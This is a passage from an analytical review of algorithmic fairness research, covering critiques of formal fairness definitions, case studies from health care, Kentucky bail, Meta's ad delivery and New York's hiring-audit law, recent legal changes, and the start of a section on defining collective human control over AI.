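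The formalism trap is the belief that a formula can capture the whole meaning of fairness. Firing a woman because of her race is illegal, while firing her for another reason may be legal, and a definition that looks only at outcomes cannot distinguish the two. Turning the four-fifths rule into a formula similarly leaves out the legal argument that follows a failure. In American law, the employer can then show that its test is necessary for the job, and the worker can reply that a less discriminatory test would work as well. People also change their minds about what counts as discrimination, and building one meaning into software favours one side of that dispute. The remedy is to treat each definition as one group's answer to its own problem, and to ask who else should have a say before the question is treated as settled. In a courtroom, this might include giving the defence lawyer a formal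 chance to dispute an algorithm's score.

A new tool can also change how the people around it think and act, which Selbst and colleagues call the ripple effect. Judges may defer to a number that looks rigorous, or resent a private company's influence on their work. They may also change their view of what sentencing is for. Punishment has at least seven recognized purposes, including rehabilitation and deterrence, but a risk score helps only with locking people up so that they can't reoffend. Defendants may react as well. The COMPAS questionnaire asks how many of a person's friends the police have arrested, and anyone who knows why the court is asking has a reason to lie. Selbst and colleagues recommend running pilot studies and asking "what if" questions, such as how a newly elected government that wanted more people in jail could use a tool built to reduce detention.

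Solutionism, the last trap, is the failure to consider that the best answer may involve no technology. A designer who starts with an algorithm and gradually adds social context never asks whether to build it. A county that wants fewer people in jail before trial could release everyone charged with a nonviolent crime by default, which needs no risk score. Selbst and colleagues therefore suggest going through the traps in reverse order, starting with whether a technical solution is appropriate, and being willing to shelve the project.

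The whole argument rests on examples, some of them hypothetical. It doesn't show how often fairness research falls into each trap, or whether projects that avoid the traps do better.

### Measuring the wrong thing

An algorithm can also go wrong before anyone chooses a fairness definition. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, start from what social scientists call constructs, which are things that nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. Researchers have to infer them from something observable, and each inference needs assumptions. Even a person's height comes with errors:

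measured height = true height + error.

Averaging many measurements removes random errors. But men exaggerate their height on dating sites more than women do, so averages from a million profiles would still overstate the height difference between men and women.

Social scientists mainly test a measure for reliability and validity. A measure is reliable if repeated measurements agree when the thing being measured has not changed. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next under a system that judged teachers by their pupils' test results. A measure is valid if it captures the intended concept, and Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven aspects, including the consequences of using the measure. COMPAS has a validity problem because it counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Comparing it with another tool that also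 uses arrests would give false reassurance.

The same gap appears in many other places. Some American health programmes have measured how much care patients need by how much their care cost, which underestimates the needs of Black patients who had less access to care. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of an employer who measures the quality of staff by their past salaries and so reproduces existing pay gaps. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system added up the wages a claimant received in a one-month period. A claimant paid £1,000 a month, on 30 March and again on 29 April, could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. The developers could have caught this by checking whether a claimant's calculated income stayed the same when the period started on a different day.

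So far this is a case for better formalization, since many of the tests are statistical. Researchers have also used these tests outside fairness. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), for example, applies them to language models that act as judges.

Jacobs and Wallach also argue that fairness is itself a construct, and an "essentially contested" one, meaning that it has several competing and sometimes conflicting meanings. ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right about COMPAS, because they were measuring different ideas of fairness. Treating their disagreement as a dispute about formulas hides a choice of values from the defendants it affects. This argument seems right about COMPAS, but it is less useful when people disagree about both measurement and the meaning of fairness, as they do when one side thinks arrests are a poor measure of crime and also cares more about false positives.

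### Changing what surrounds the decision

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, uses the case of a perfect tool to argue that the field has the wrong target. If the measurements were valid and the tool never made a mistake, the impossibility theorems would not apply. In Broward County the tool would still flag a larger share of Black defendants than of white defendants, and a court that followed it would jail Black defendants more often. Green attributes the difference in risk to past and present oppression, not only to biased policing. On this view, the court would appear perfectly fair while punishing Black communities for conditions that injustice created.

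Green calls the usual approach formal fairness, because it considers people only at the moment of decision. He proposes substantive fairness, which draws on theories of equality in law and philosophy and also considers what happens before and after the decision. The first step is to ask whether a disparity reflects a social hierarchy, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If neither is true, he accepts the usual formal methods. Otherwise he recommends two kinds of reform.

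Green's relational response reduces the disparity before it reaches the decision-maker. For pretrial detention, that could mean better access to education and housing, or repealing laws that legislators had used to subjugate minorities. The structural response reduces the harm an unfavourable decision causes. A court could stop detaining people for minor offences, or offer high-risk defendants support instead of detention. In college admissions, the relational response would improve the schooling of Black children, and the structural response would make it easier to live comfortably without a degree. Green chooses reforms first, then asks whether an algorithm could help. Several American states, for example, use software to clear old criminal records faster.

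The relational response would remove the conflict if it made base rates equal. But that could take decades, and judges have to decide now whether to release defendants.

The structural response leaves the mathematics unchanged but lowers the stakes. The conflict can still return in another form if help is scarce. Suppose Broward County had offered its support programme only to people whom COMPAS rated higher risk. Among people whom the police later rearrested, white defendants were more likely to have a low rating, so white defendants who needed help would have missed out more often. Missing out on help is much better than going to jail, which supports Green's case for changing the stakes, but people would still have to decide which errors to equalize.

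Green accepts that no imperfect tool can satisfy all the definitions while society is unequal. He argues more persuasively that people who treat the theorem as a limit on justice may stop looking at policies the model leaves out. He also thinks a mathematical model would distort substantive equality. That is too pessimistic about at least some of the omitted policies, since Penn and Patty's model already includes the size of a penalty and its effect on base rates.

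### Is it a mistake to call an algorithm fair?

Selbst and colleagues remarked in 2019 that treating fairness as a property of technology is a category error. Narayanan built his 2025 essay around this point. He distinguishes two ways to understand the claim that an algorithm is fair. If the claim is about the algorithm's statistics, it can be true but has little to do with what happens to people. If it is about the whole institution that makes the decision, nobody can check it by examining the algorithm alone. The institution includes the managers who set policy, the staff who apply it, and the software, a combination Narayanan calls an algorithmic bureaucracy.

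An audit of a hiring test, for example, can miss unfairness in who has to take it. Employers mostly use automated video interviews and screening games for jobs in shops and call centres, and rarely for the psychologists and engineers who build such tools. Poorer applicants therefore bear most of the indignity of performing for a machine. The usual fairness measures can't detect this because each compares people within a single system, and the engineers aren't among the applicants it screens.

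Still, "category error" is too strong if it means that statistics about an algorithm are meaningless. A car's safety depends on the driver and the road, but engineers can still learn something important by testing the brakes separately. Narayanan seems to agree, since the textbook he co-wrote describes unequal error rates as a meaningful warning that the wider system may be discriminating, though never as a constraint for designers to satisfy. His argument is strongest against a company that tests only its algorithm and then claims that its hiring is fair.

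His deeper objection comes from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials work out their goals while choosing between specific policies. They don't, and couldn't, first decide on their goals, then look for the policy that best achieves them, and then have staff carry it out, as many technologists imagine. An official has no general answer to how much freedom is worth compared with security. But she can choose between two specific policies, one with slightly more freedom and the other with slightly more security, and she finds out what she values by choosing. Officials can also agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it.

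An algorithm usually needs a goal before anyone can train it. If Lindblom is right, somebody has to write down a goal that the officials don't yet have, and a programmer may end up picking whatever is technically convenient. Narayanan thinks something like this has happened with organ transplants. Doctors and the public may care about who deserves an organ as well as about saving the most years of life. Algorithms have prioritized total benefit, apparently without much public debate.

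Even if Lindblom is right, mathematics is very useful, because officials need to know what specific policies would do in order to choose between them. A regulator who can't say what fairness is worth in general might still be able to choose between two lending rules after seeing estimates of what each would cost, like those Hardt and colleagues made. Narayanan similarly suggests that people may have to work out their goals while building and evaluating the model.

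He also wants more numbers in some places. He praises a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people whether they would rather be the victim of a given crime or spend a given amount of time in jail. The answers implied that even short detention is so harmful that no existing risk tool can identify anyone dangerous enough to justify it. Researchers can use a calculation like this to question detention itself, which they don't do when they compare error rates.

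### Useful without being a solution

*Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) takes the critics seriously and rejects the idea that technology can solve injustice by itself. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who helped prove the 2016 theorem on scores, also co-wrote this paper. It argues that formal work can help people who want much deeper change, and describes four ways such work can do so.

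Measurement can help diagnose a problem. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face-analysis systems and found that they performed worse on women and people with darker skin. The study didn't offer a technical fix, but Microsoft and IBM then reported improvements to their products, and later research and campaigning led several governments to restrict facial recognition. The danger is that people may start to treat the measure itself as the goal. Regulators intended the four-fifths rule as a warning sign, but some practitioners now enforce it strictly while overlooking other kinds of discrimination.

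Computing can also act as a "formalizer", forcing people to make choices that vague language lets them avoid. Suppose a city can afford one grant, which could reduce family A's risk of financial ruin from 50% to 10%, or family B's from 90% to 80%. "Helping families in need" could mean having the fewest families ruined, which favors A, or protecting whoever is worst off, which favors B. Once somebody writes down the objective, the public can debate it if officials disclose it. Often, though, people choose the objective based on the data available. Some pretrial tools predict whether a defendant will miss a court date for any reason, although the legal concern is defendants who flee or commit violence, so somebody who couldn't get a lift to court counts as a risk.

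Technical experts can use formal work as a rebuttal by showing what a technology can't do, as with the 2016 theorem. In another case, a group of experts told US immigration authorities that no computational method could reliably predict whether a visa applicant would become a "positively contributing member of society", and the agency later dropped the plan. But telling people that a tool doesn't work invites them to improve it. For example, opponents who argued that surveillance cameras were ineffective had made no case against effective ones.

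The last role is synecdoche, in which a part stands for the whole. Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* is mainly about poverty, but its focus on algorithms probably attracted readers who would not have picked up a book about welfare policy. Attention can also stay on the software. When a Finnish company paid a prison for inmates to label data for AI, the story ran mostly in the technology press, although cheap prison labour is much older than AI.

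These roles answer the charge of solutionism well. An expert who proves that a tool can't do its job may give officials the best reason not to build it, and the proof has to be formal. But the paper is a collection of possibilities and selected successes. Abebe and colleagues acknowledge that the extent of mass incarceration and homelessness in America is well known, but that this knowledge has not produced the political will to deal with either.

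### Counting what happens next

Researchers can also extend formal models to include what critics say is missing. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) added the effect of a decision on the person who receives it. In their model, borrowers' credit scores rise when they repay a loan and fall when they default. Liu and colleagues used the model to examine whether fairness rules for lenders raise or lower the average score of the group the rules are supposed to protect.

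Suppose repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's score and defaulting subtracts 100. A loan then raises someone's expected score only if their chance of repaying is above two-thirds. The bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it expects to profit only when the chance of repayment is above 80%. In group A, 20% of applicants have a 90% chance of repaying, 30% have a 70% chance and 50% have a 40% chance. In group B, 80% have a 90% chance and the rest have a 40% chance.

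| Share of group A that gets a loan | Who gets one | Change in A's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Everyone with a 90% chance | +7 |
| 50% | Also everyone with a 70% chance | +8.5 |
| 80% | Also 30 of every 50 people with a 40% chance | −3.5 |

Without a fairness rule, the bank lends to 20% of A and 80% of B. Demographic parity requires it to lend to both groups at the same rate. If A makes up a tenth of all applicants, the bank profits most by lending to 80% of each group. Many people in A then get loans that they will probably fail to repay, and A's average score falls. If A makes up a third of applicants, those loans would cost the bank too much, so it lends to 50% of each group instead, and A does better than it would have without the rule. Equal opportunity also harms A when the group is a tenth of applicants. The bank would lend to about 85% of A, and A's average score would fall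 by 5.6 points.

Liu and colleagues prove that both rules can help or harm the protected group, and that neither is always the safer choice. They also prove that a bank with no fairness rule never lowers the group's average score, as long as a loan needs a higher chance of repayment to be profitable than to raise the borrower's score on average. This is a limited argument for leaving banks alone, because the model assumes that refusing a loan doesn't affect the applicant's score. The case for fairness rules also gets stronger if the bank underestimates how many people in A would repay. Liu and colleagues suggest instead maximizing A's average score directly, subject to a limit on the bank's lost profit. In the example, with a high enough limit, the bank would lend to 50% of A and leave its lending to B unchanged.

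*The Long Arc of Fairness* (2022) places this among the earliest technical work on fairness over time, and much more has followed. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022), for example, builds a limit on later harm into a model's training.

*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026), the most recent result here, is more encouraging about fairness rules. It studies lenders that choose how much weight to give fairness relative to their own losses. Before the lender uses a policy, making it fairer increases the lender's loss. But borrowers come back with changed scores, and by then a fairer policy can be better for both sides. When the aim is to help the worse-off group without lowering anyone's acceptance rate, this happens if borderline applicants from the disadvantaged group later cause the lender smaller losses when it lends to them than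 when it refuses them. However, if the lender's loss depends only on how accurately it classifies applicants, it can also gain when they become less creditworthy, because someone who will almost certainly default is easy to classify.

### What a bigger model can and can't fix

Liu's bank example shows that part of the conceptual critique applies only to narrow models, because a researcher can add to a model the effects of a loan, or the rate at which judges override a score in each group. The portability trap is a reason to recheck a model's assumptions in each new setting, and most of the measurement problems are reasons to find better data. None of these criticisms is an objection to formalization in principle.

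In practice, each addition needs its own evidence. Liu and colleagues' alternative works only if somebody can predict how loans will affect people's scores. A model can include only the side effects its designer thought of. Selbst and colleagues warn that when too little is known about a setting, approximations are as likely to make things worse as better. A larger model is also harder for a defendant or a local reporter to question.

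Lindblom's argument and the point about contested meanings go further, because adding variables to a model doesn't help if people disagree about the goal or haven't worked it out yet. Both count against building a goal into software and never revisiting it, but much less against using a model to compare policies. Laws also fix the meaning of contested ideas, and a published formula may be easier to challenge than a judge's private hunch. A lot depends on whether the people affected can find out what the formula is and get it changed.

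The procedural objection is the hardest to answer with a better model. Researchers can count how many people appeal a decision, how long they wait and how many win. But when a welfare agency wrongly accuses someone of fraud, that person usually wants a chance to respond, and making the algorithm more accurate doesn't provide one.

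## Evidence from institutions that used the metrics

The third test was whether outcomes for people improved. The ideal study would randomly assign some courts or employers to adopt a fairness measure, but nobody seems to have run one. The best evidence comes from four American cases involving a health-care algorithm, pretrial risk scores in Kentucky, Meta's delivery of adverts, and New York City's law on hiring software.

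### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complicated illnesses. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to help choose who gets in. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) studied one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Outside researchers rarely have access to the workings of a commercial algorithm, but this group had the algorithm's inputs and scores and the patients' later medical records. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

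At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The developer had trained the algorithm to predict the cost of a patient's care, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably because of poorer access to care, lower trust in doctors and discrimination. The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059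 for white patients. An auditor who checked calibration against cost would therefore have passed the algorithm. The calibration check found the problem only because somebody questioned the use of cost and checked the scores against illness instead.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way to predict different outcomes. The table describes the 3% of patients each model rated highest.

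| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share, without any fairness constraint. The doctors who reviewed the original scores corrected them much less. Enrolled patients were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

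After finishing the study, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer had the model predict a measure that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84% to 7,758. They measured this reduction by rerunning the model on the manufacturer's records, before any hospital had used the new version to choose patients.

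According to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, two New York regulatory officials told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm, Impact Pro, did not discriminate, or to stop using it. Omar's *Unabashed Bias* recounts that the manufacturer defended the algorithm's accuracy for its original purpose. Another vendor, Milliman, tested two of its own models in 2020 and reported no sign of bias by the study's definition. Vendors have an obvious interest in passing their own tests, but the study had at least given them a better way to test for bias.

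Ziad Obermeyer later worked with other insurers. In a 2023 Commonwealth Fund interview, *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias?*, he reported that every cost-predicting algorithm his team had checked was biased. He thought the same fixes worked there too, or at least expected them to. Most of the organizations had no list of the algorithms they used. When he suggested making one and testing every algorithm on it, they all said it sounded like a lot of work. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) told the US Senate Finance Committee that many of the biased algorithms were still in use.

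This is probably the field's best example of a fairness analysis that found a serious problem and a workable remedy. But nobody seems to have published how many more Black patients got into a programme as a result, or whether they became healthier.

### What Kentucky's judges did with the scores

Kentucky passed a law in 2011 that required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. The law attached no fairness measure to the score, so the case can't show whether such measures work. But it shows what can happen between a score and a decision, a step that designers leave out of the model when they fall into the framing trap.

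Narayanan cites a 2018 simulation study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. It estimated that if judges followed an algorithm's predictions when deciding which defendants to release, they could cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime, while also reducing racial disparities.

Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) examined judges' decisions in more than a million Kentucky cases. The state's risk-assessment law changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased the share of defendants they released. Missed court dates and crime by released defendants also went up. Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges were soon "going back to their prior ways", and by the start of 2016 more than half of the initial effect had disappeared. Nobody oversaw how judges used the scores, and judges faced no penalty for ignoring them.

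Releases rose more for white defendants than for Black defendants. Stevenson found that this difference came from where defendants lived rather than from a biased score. Judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did. Within the same county, releases rose by similar amounts for both races.

Suppose a rural county has 900 white and 100 Black defendants, and a city has 500 of each. Judges in both places release half of each group. After the reform, the rural judges release 60% of both groups and the city judges release 52% of both. Across the two places, judges now release 57% of white defendants and 53% of Black defendants. This gap exists even though no judge treats the races differently, and an audit of the score would not find it.

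Individual judges may also have contributed to the gap. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) also found that judges in whiter counties responded more to the reform. But it found that even the same judge was more likely to override a recommendation of release without bail for a Black defendant than for a white defendant with a similar, moderate score. The two studies disagree about whether judges treated similar people alike, but both attribute at least part of the gap to judges' responses.

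Judges may be right to override the score. Narayanan points to research finding that they often do so for good moral reasons, such as a young defendant's lower culpability. In another study, 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they had information it lacked. This suggests most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but it doesn't show how to tell in advance whose overrides to trust.

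Results elsewhere vary widely. An opinion article in The Hill reports that pretrial detention fell dramatically in New Jersey after the state adopted risk assessment, but rose in Lucas County, Ohio. New Jersey nearly abolished cash bail at the same time, so the decline can't be attributed to risk assessment alone. *Judging Risk* found that judges' use of risk assessment in sentencing was "highly variable" even in Virginia, whose tool many people regard as a national model. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), dozens of jurisdictions, including at least six entire states, had adopted pretrial risk assessment by 2018. Most of them could expect Kentucky's problem in some form, because the effect of an advisory tool depends on how judges use it.

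### Meta's adverts

Meta came closest to building a fairness measure into a system that millions of people use. Facebook decides who sees an advert partly by predicting who will respond to it. For *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job adverts and aimed them all at the same broad audience. Facebook showed the adverts for supermarket cashiers to an audience that was 85% female, although the researchers had not targeted women.

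The US Justice Department sued Meta over housing adverts in June 2022, and the two sides settled immediately. Meta agreed to build the Variance Reduction System, which it began using for housing adverts in January 2023 and later extended to jobs and credit. While an advert is running, the system compares the people who have seen it with everyone the advertiser was trying to reach. If the mix of sexes or estimated races differs too much, the system changes the advert's bids to reach particular users. The comparison is close to demographic parity, since the system measures whether each eligible group sees the advert at the same rate.

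The settlement required that, by the end of 2023, the difference between the two audiences be 10% or less by sex for 91.7% of the housing adverts it covered, and by estimated race for 81% of them. An outside company would check the figures.

Basileal Imana, Zeyu Shen, John Heidemann and Aleksandra Korolova evaluated the system in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025). They first found that Meta could meet the settlement's terms without giving people more access to opportunities. One reason is that the settlement counts impressions, or showings of an advert, instead of people. Suppose half the eligible audience is male, and an advert reaches 600 women and 400 men once each. If Meta then shows it again to 200 of those men, each sex has 600 impressions and the gap disappears, although no additional men have seen the advert. Meta could also close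 the gap by showing the advert to fewer women. The terms also allowed Meta to apply the system only to small advertisers.

Imana and colleagues then ran real adverts. The system reduced the differences between groups but raised the cost of reaching each person. If the cost rose from 10 cents to 12.5 cents, for example, $100 would reach 800 people instead of 1,000. The researchers also tested a simpler method of their own, which reduced the differences while reaching more people in every group at a lower cost. The extra cost therefore came from how Meta had met the target, and making delivery fairer did not require it.

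This is better evidence than most of the field has, because outsiders tested a live system and found a change in who saw adverts. But neither the settlement's targets nor the outside evaluation measured whether anyone found a home they would otherwise have missed. The settlement was also due to expire in June 2026.

### New York City's audit law

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

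The law's central measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool passes 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The audit must report ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of them. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so even a tool with a ratio far below the four-fifths threshold can comply if the employer publishes the result.

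For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices to candidates. Only 18 employers, or fewer than 5%, had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice. The others did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgement or largely determine the outcome, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its tool doesn't count.

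Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools may treat groups roughly equally, or employers with bad results may have stopped using their tools. Either would be good news, unlike a third possibility, that employers with bad results decided the law didn't apply to them. The published audits don't show which of these explanations is right.

The latest official audit, which the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025, examined the city department that enforces the law. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and operators failed to send three-quarters of the calls to the right place.

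Even full compliance would not show that the tools work. Narayanan describes a German test of Retorio, a product that assesses applicants from video. The same video got a much higher score when journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

### What dataset tests can and can't add

Far more studies of fairness measures use stored datasets than follow real institutions. With a stored dataset, a researcher can compare a model's decisions about the same people with and without a fairness rule, which nobody could do in Kentucky.

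In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (September 2026), Narla tested a common tool called ThresholdOptimizer in eight settings, including criminal justice, lending, health care and education. The tool adjusts the cutoff for each group without changing the trained model, following the method that Hardt and his co-authors proposed in 2016. Narla measured the largest difference between any two groups' selection rates before and after applying the tool, for 21 combinations of model and setting.

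When the initial gap was above 20 percentage points, the tool reduced it in 9 of 14 cases. When the gap was below 5 points, the tool made it worse in 3 of 4 cases. Narla therefore advises measuring the gap before trying to correct it, since a correction can create a problem where there was hardly any. Two of the eight settings use the same law school data, and counting that data once leaves 6 improvements in 11 cases or 7 in 12, depending on which version is kept. The evidence that the tool worsens small gaps is even weaker, because two of those three cases come from a single dataset about loans to farm businesses, which Narla grouped by type of business and not by race or sex.

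Most of the failures at the high end were measurement problems. Narla's test data from Broward County included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. A group of one has a selection rate of either 0% or 100%, so it can easily produce the largest gap. The table shows the results after Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, which removed only eight of the 1,235 defendants.

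| Model | Gap before and after, all groups | Gap before and after, groups of at least 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.545 → 0.714 | 0.385 → 0.187 |
| Random forest | 0.568 → 0.714 | 0.202 → 0.163 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.857 → 0.571 | 0.361 → 0.200 |

The figures 0.857, 0.714 and 0.571 are six-sevenths, five-sevenths and four-sevenths, which suggests they depended mostly on the models' predictions for individual Asian defendants. After the same correction in every setting, 13 of the 14 high-disparity cases improved. The remaining case improved when Narla chose the cutoffs using people the model had not seen in training.

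Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues more generally that fixed thresholds such as the four-fifths rule raise false alarms about small groups and miss real disparities in larger ones. New York's audits have the same problem when they divide applicants by both race and sex, which makes the groups smaller. Excluding small groups makes the results more stable, but the audits then don't check how the tool treats people in those groups.

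A ratio can also improve while people are treated worse. One of Narla's models predicted loan defaults and flagged borrowers in the lowest quarter of incomes 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. The tool brought the ratio to 0.97, close to parity. But the share of borrowers flagged rose from under 4% overall to about 40% in every income group, twice the actual default rate. A lender that refused everyone flagged would now turn away far more poor borrowers than before. Some of the increase in flagging came from a change in what the cutoffs were meant to optimize, and Narla did not separate that from the effect of the fairness rule. Imana and colleagues warned of a similar problem at Meta, where a gap could also close because everyone was worse off.

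Narla also checked what an institution would see after launch. Nine of the 21 corrected models still had gaps above 10 points, a common rule-of-thumb limit, so continuous monitoring would have flagged them almost immediately. Five others met the limit at first and exceeded it only because Narla simulated drift. No lender or court used any of these models, so the study can't show how loan officers or judges would have responded to them.

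### The law behind the fixes

Meta changed its system because the government sued. The case relied partly on disparate impact, the legal doctrine that a practice can be discriminatory if it harms one group more than another without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended the harm. Fairness metrics fit this doctrine well because they show differences in results without requiring proof of motive.

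The US federal government has been abandoning the disparate impact doctrine since April 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints of job discrimination, then gave its staff until the end of September to close cases that relied only on the doctrine. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed it from its rules for organizations that receive federal money.

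Workers can still sue over disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991 and an executive order can't repeal a statute. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed job applicants over 40 to join a nationwide case against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen candidates. Since October 2025, California's employment rules have treated bias testing as relevant evidence in discrimination cases, which gives employers a reason to test.

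Health care still has a specific federal rule from 2024. It bars discrimination through tools that support decisions about patients' care and requires providers to make reasonable efforts to identify the tools they use. Identifying these tools at least resembles making the list of algorithms that Obermeyer had suggested. The American College of Radiology reported in 2025 that staff changes and the removal of guidance had made the government's enforcement plans unclear. In June 2026, the federal health department announced that a court had struck down the wider regulation's provisions on gender identity but that its core protections remained in effect (HHS, 2026).

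The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment taking effect that month had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. It will be some time before anyone can judge whether these duties work better than New York's.

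This matters a great deal for a coalition that had relied on existing law to make companies listen. A company can calculate an impact ratio as easily as before, but it has less to fear from a federal agency if the ratio is bad. Private lawsuits are only a partial substitute, because they are slow and a rejected applicant may not know that software was involved, let alone how it treated other applicants.

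The law also restricts the remedies. The 1991 act that protected disparate-impact claims in employment also banned different cutoffs by race on employment tests, as part of its ban on race-norming. Narla's tool sets different cutoffs for different groups, so an American employer could not lawfully use it to correct a racial gap in a hiring test. Changing the outcome a model predicts, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, avoids this problem because everyone still faces the same rule. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisited the health-care case to see how the choice of inputs affects which patients a model selects. Changing the inputs is another possible remedy that requires no separate rule for each race.

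### Was the movement "minimally effective"?

Narayanan concludes that the fairness movement has been "only minimally effective at preventing harms" from automated decisions. He gives three examples of companies or public bodies that did fix a discriminatory algorithm. One is Meta's system, though he cites Imana and colleagues for doubts about it. Amazon scrapped an experimental résumé screener that was biased against women. Police in Durham, England, changed a tool for assessing suspects because of concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. He says none of this would have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal action or the threat of it. He calls the movement's persistence in applying that pressure a notable achievement.

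Narayanan thinks cases like these are rare because most harmful systems have problems that a fairness measure can't fix. In the Netherlands, officials used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud without giving them a proper chance to appeal, and the prime minister and his cabinet later resigned over it. Narayanan also describes how Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery in 2016, apparently on cost alone. White residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in a neighbourhood that qualified. Anyone can measure that gap, but how much of it a retailer should have to correct is a political question, and redistribution remains unpopular with much of the American public.

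The four cases mostly support Narayanan's verdict. New York required a fairness measure and got few published results. Meta narrowed its gaps, but doing so hurt advertisers and probably meant their adverts reached fewer people. Kentucky's racial gap came largely from judges' decisions, which an audit of the score would have missed. The health-care study, which isn't among Narayanan's three, is the strongest counterexample, but more than four years later its author was still telling senators about biased algorithms in use.

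However, Narayanan bases his verdict on examples rather than a count of cases, and examples are a poor guide to how much harm was prevented. A company that tests a model, finds a disparity and fixes it before launch has no reason to tell anyone, so the movement's successes may be harder to see than its failures. The same applies to an employer that quietly drops a bad hiring tool because it would have to publish the audit. "Minimally effective" is a fair description of the benefits that researchers have documented. The true effect could be larger, but few studies have tried to measure it, despite more than a decade of research on fairness.

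## Attempts to formalize collective human control

Researchers have proposed several ways to define collective control precisely, but none has become standard. Some want to measure how much influence people still have. One project defines an objective that would make AI systems preserve human power. Others want better descriptions of what people value or how institutions reach decisions. Most of this work dates from 2025 and 2026, and almost no one has tested it on a real institution.

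### What control would mean for humanity

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals can't be things that would happen anyway, so a king who orders the sun to rise does not control the sunrise. Anyone in control must be able to change their goals, notice and respond to what is happening, and cope with obstacles. Any other people or machines they rely on must also work towards roughly the same goals.

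A company can lose some of this control and get it back. The payments firm Klarna introduced an AI assistant that it said did the work of 700 customer-service agents, and cut back on hiring. The assistant answered routine questions quickly, but service got much worse in unusual cases, and the chief executive promised to rehire staff. Klarna could regain control because it had a clear aim, could see that customers were dissatisfied, and had somebody with the authority to change the policy.

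Humanity has no defined authority, no explicit objectives and no designed process for noticing and correcting mistakes. Its goals emerge from billions of people arguing, trading and imitating one another. People can still act together at times, as they did when scientists noticed that chemicals called CFCs were thinning the ozone layer. Governments agreed to ban them, and the layer has gradually been recovering. This suggests that humanity has much more control over some problems than others, which would make a single score for its overall control hard to interpret.

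### Indicators of human influence

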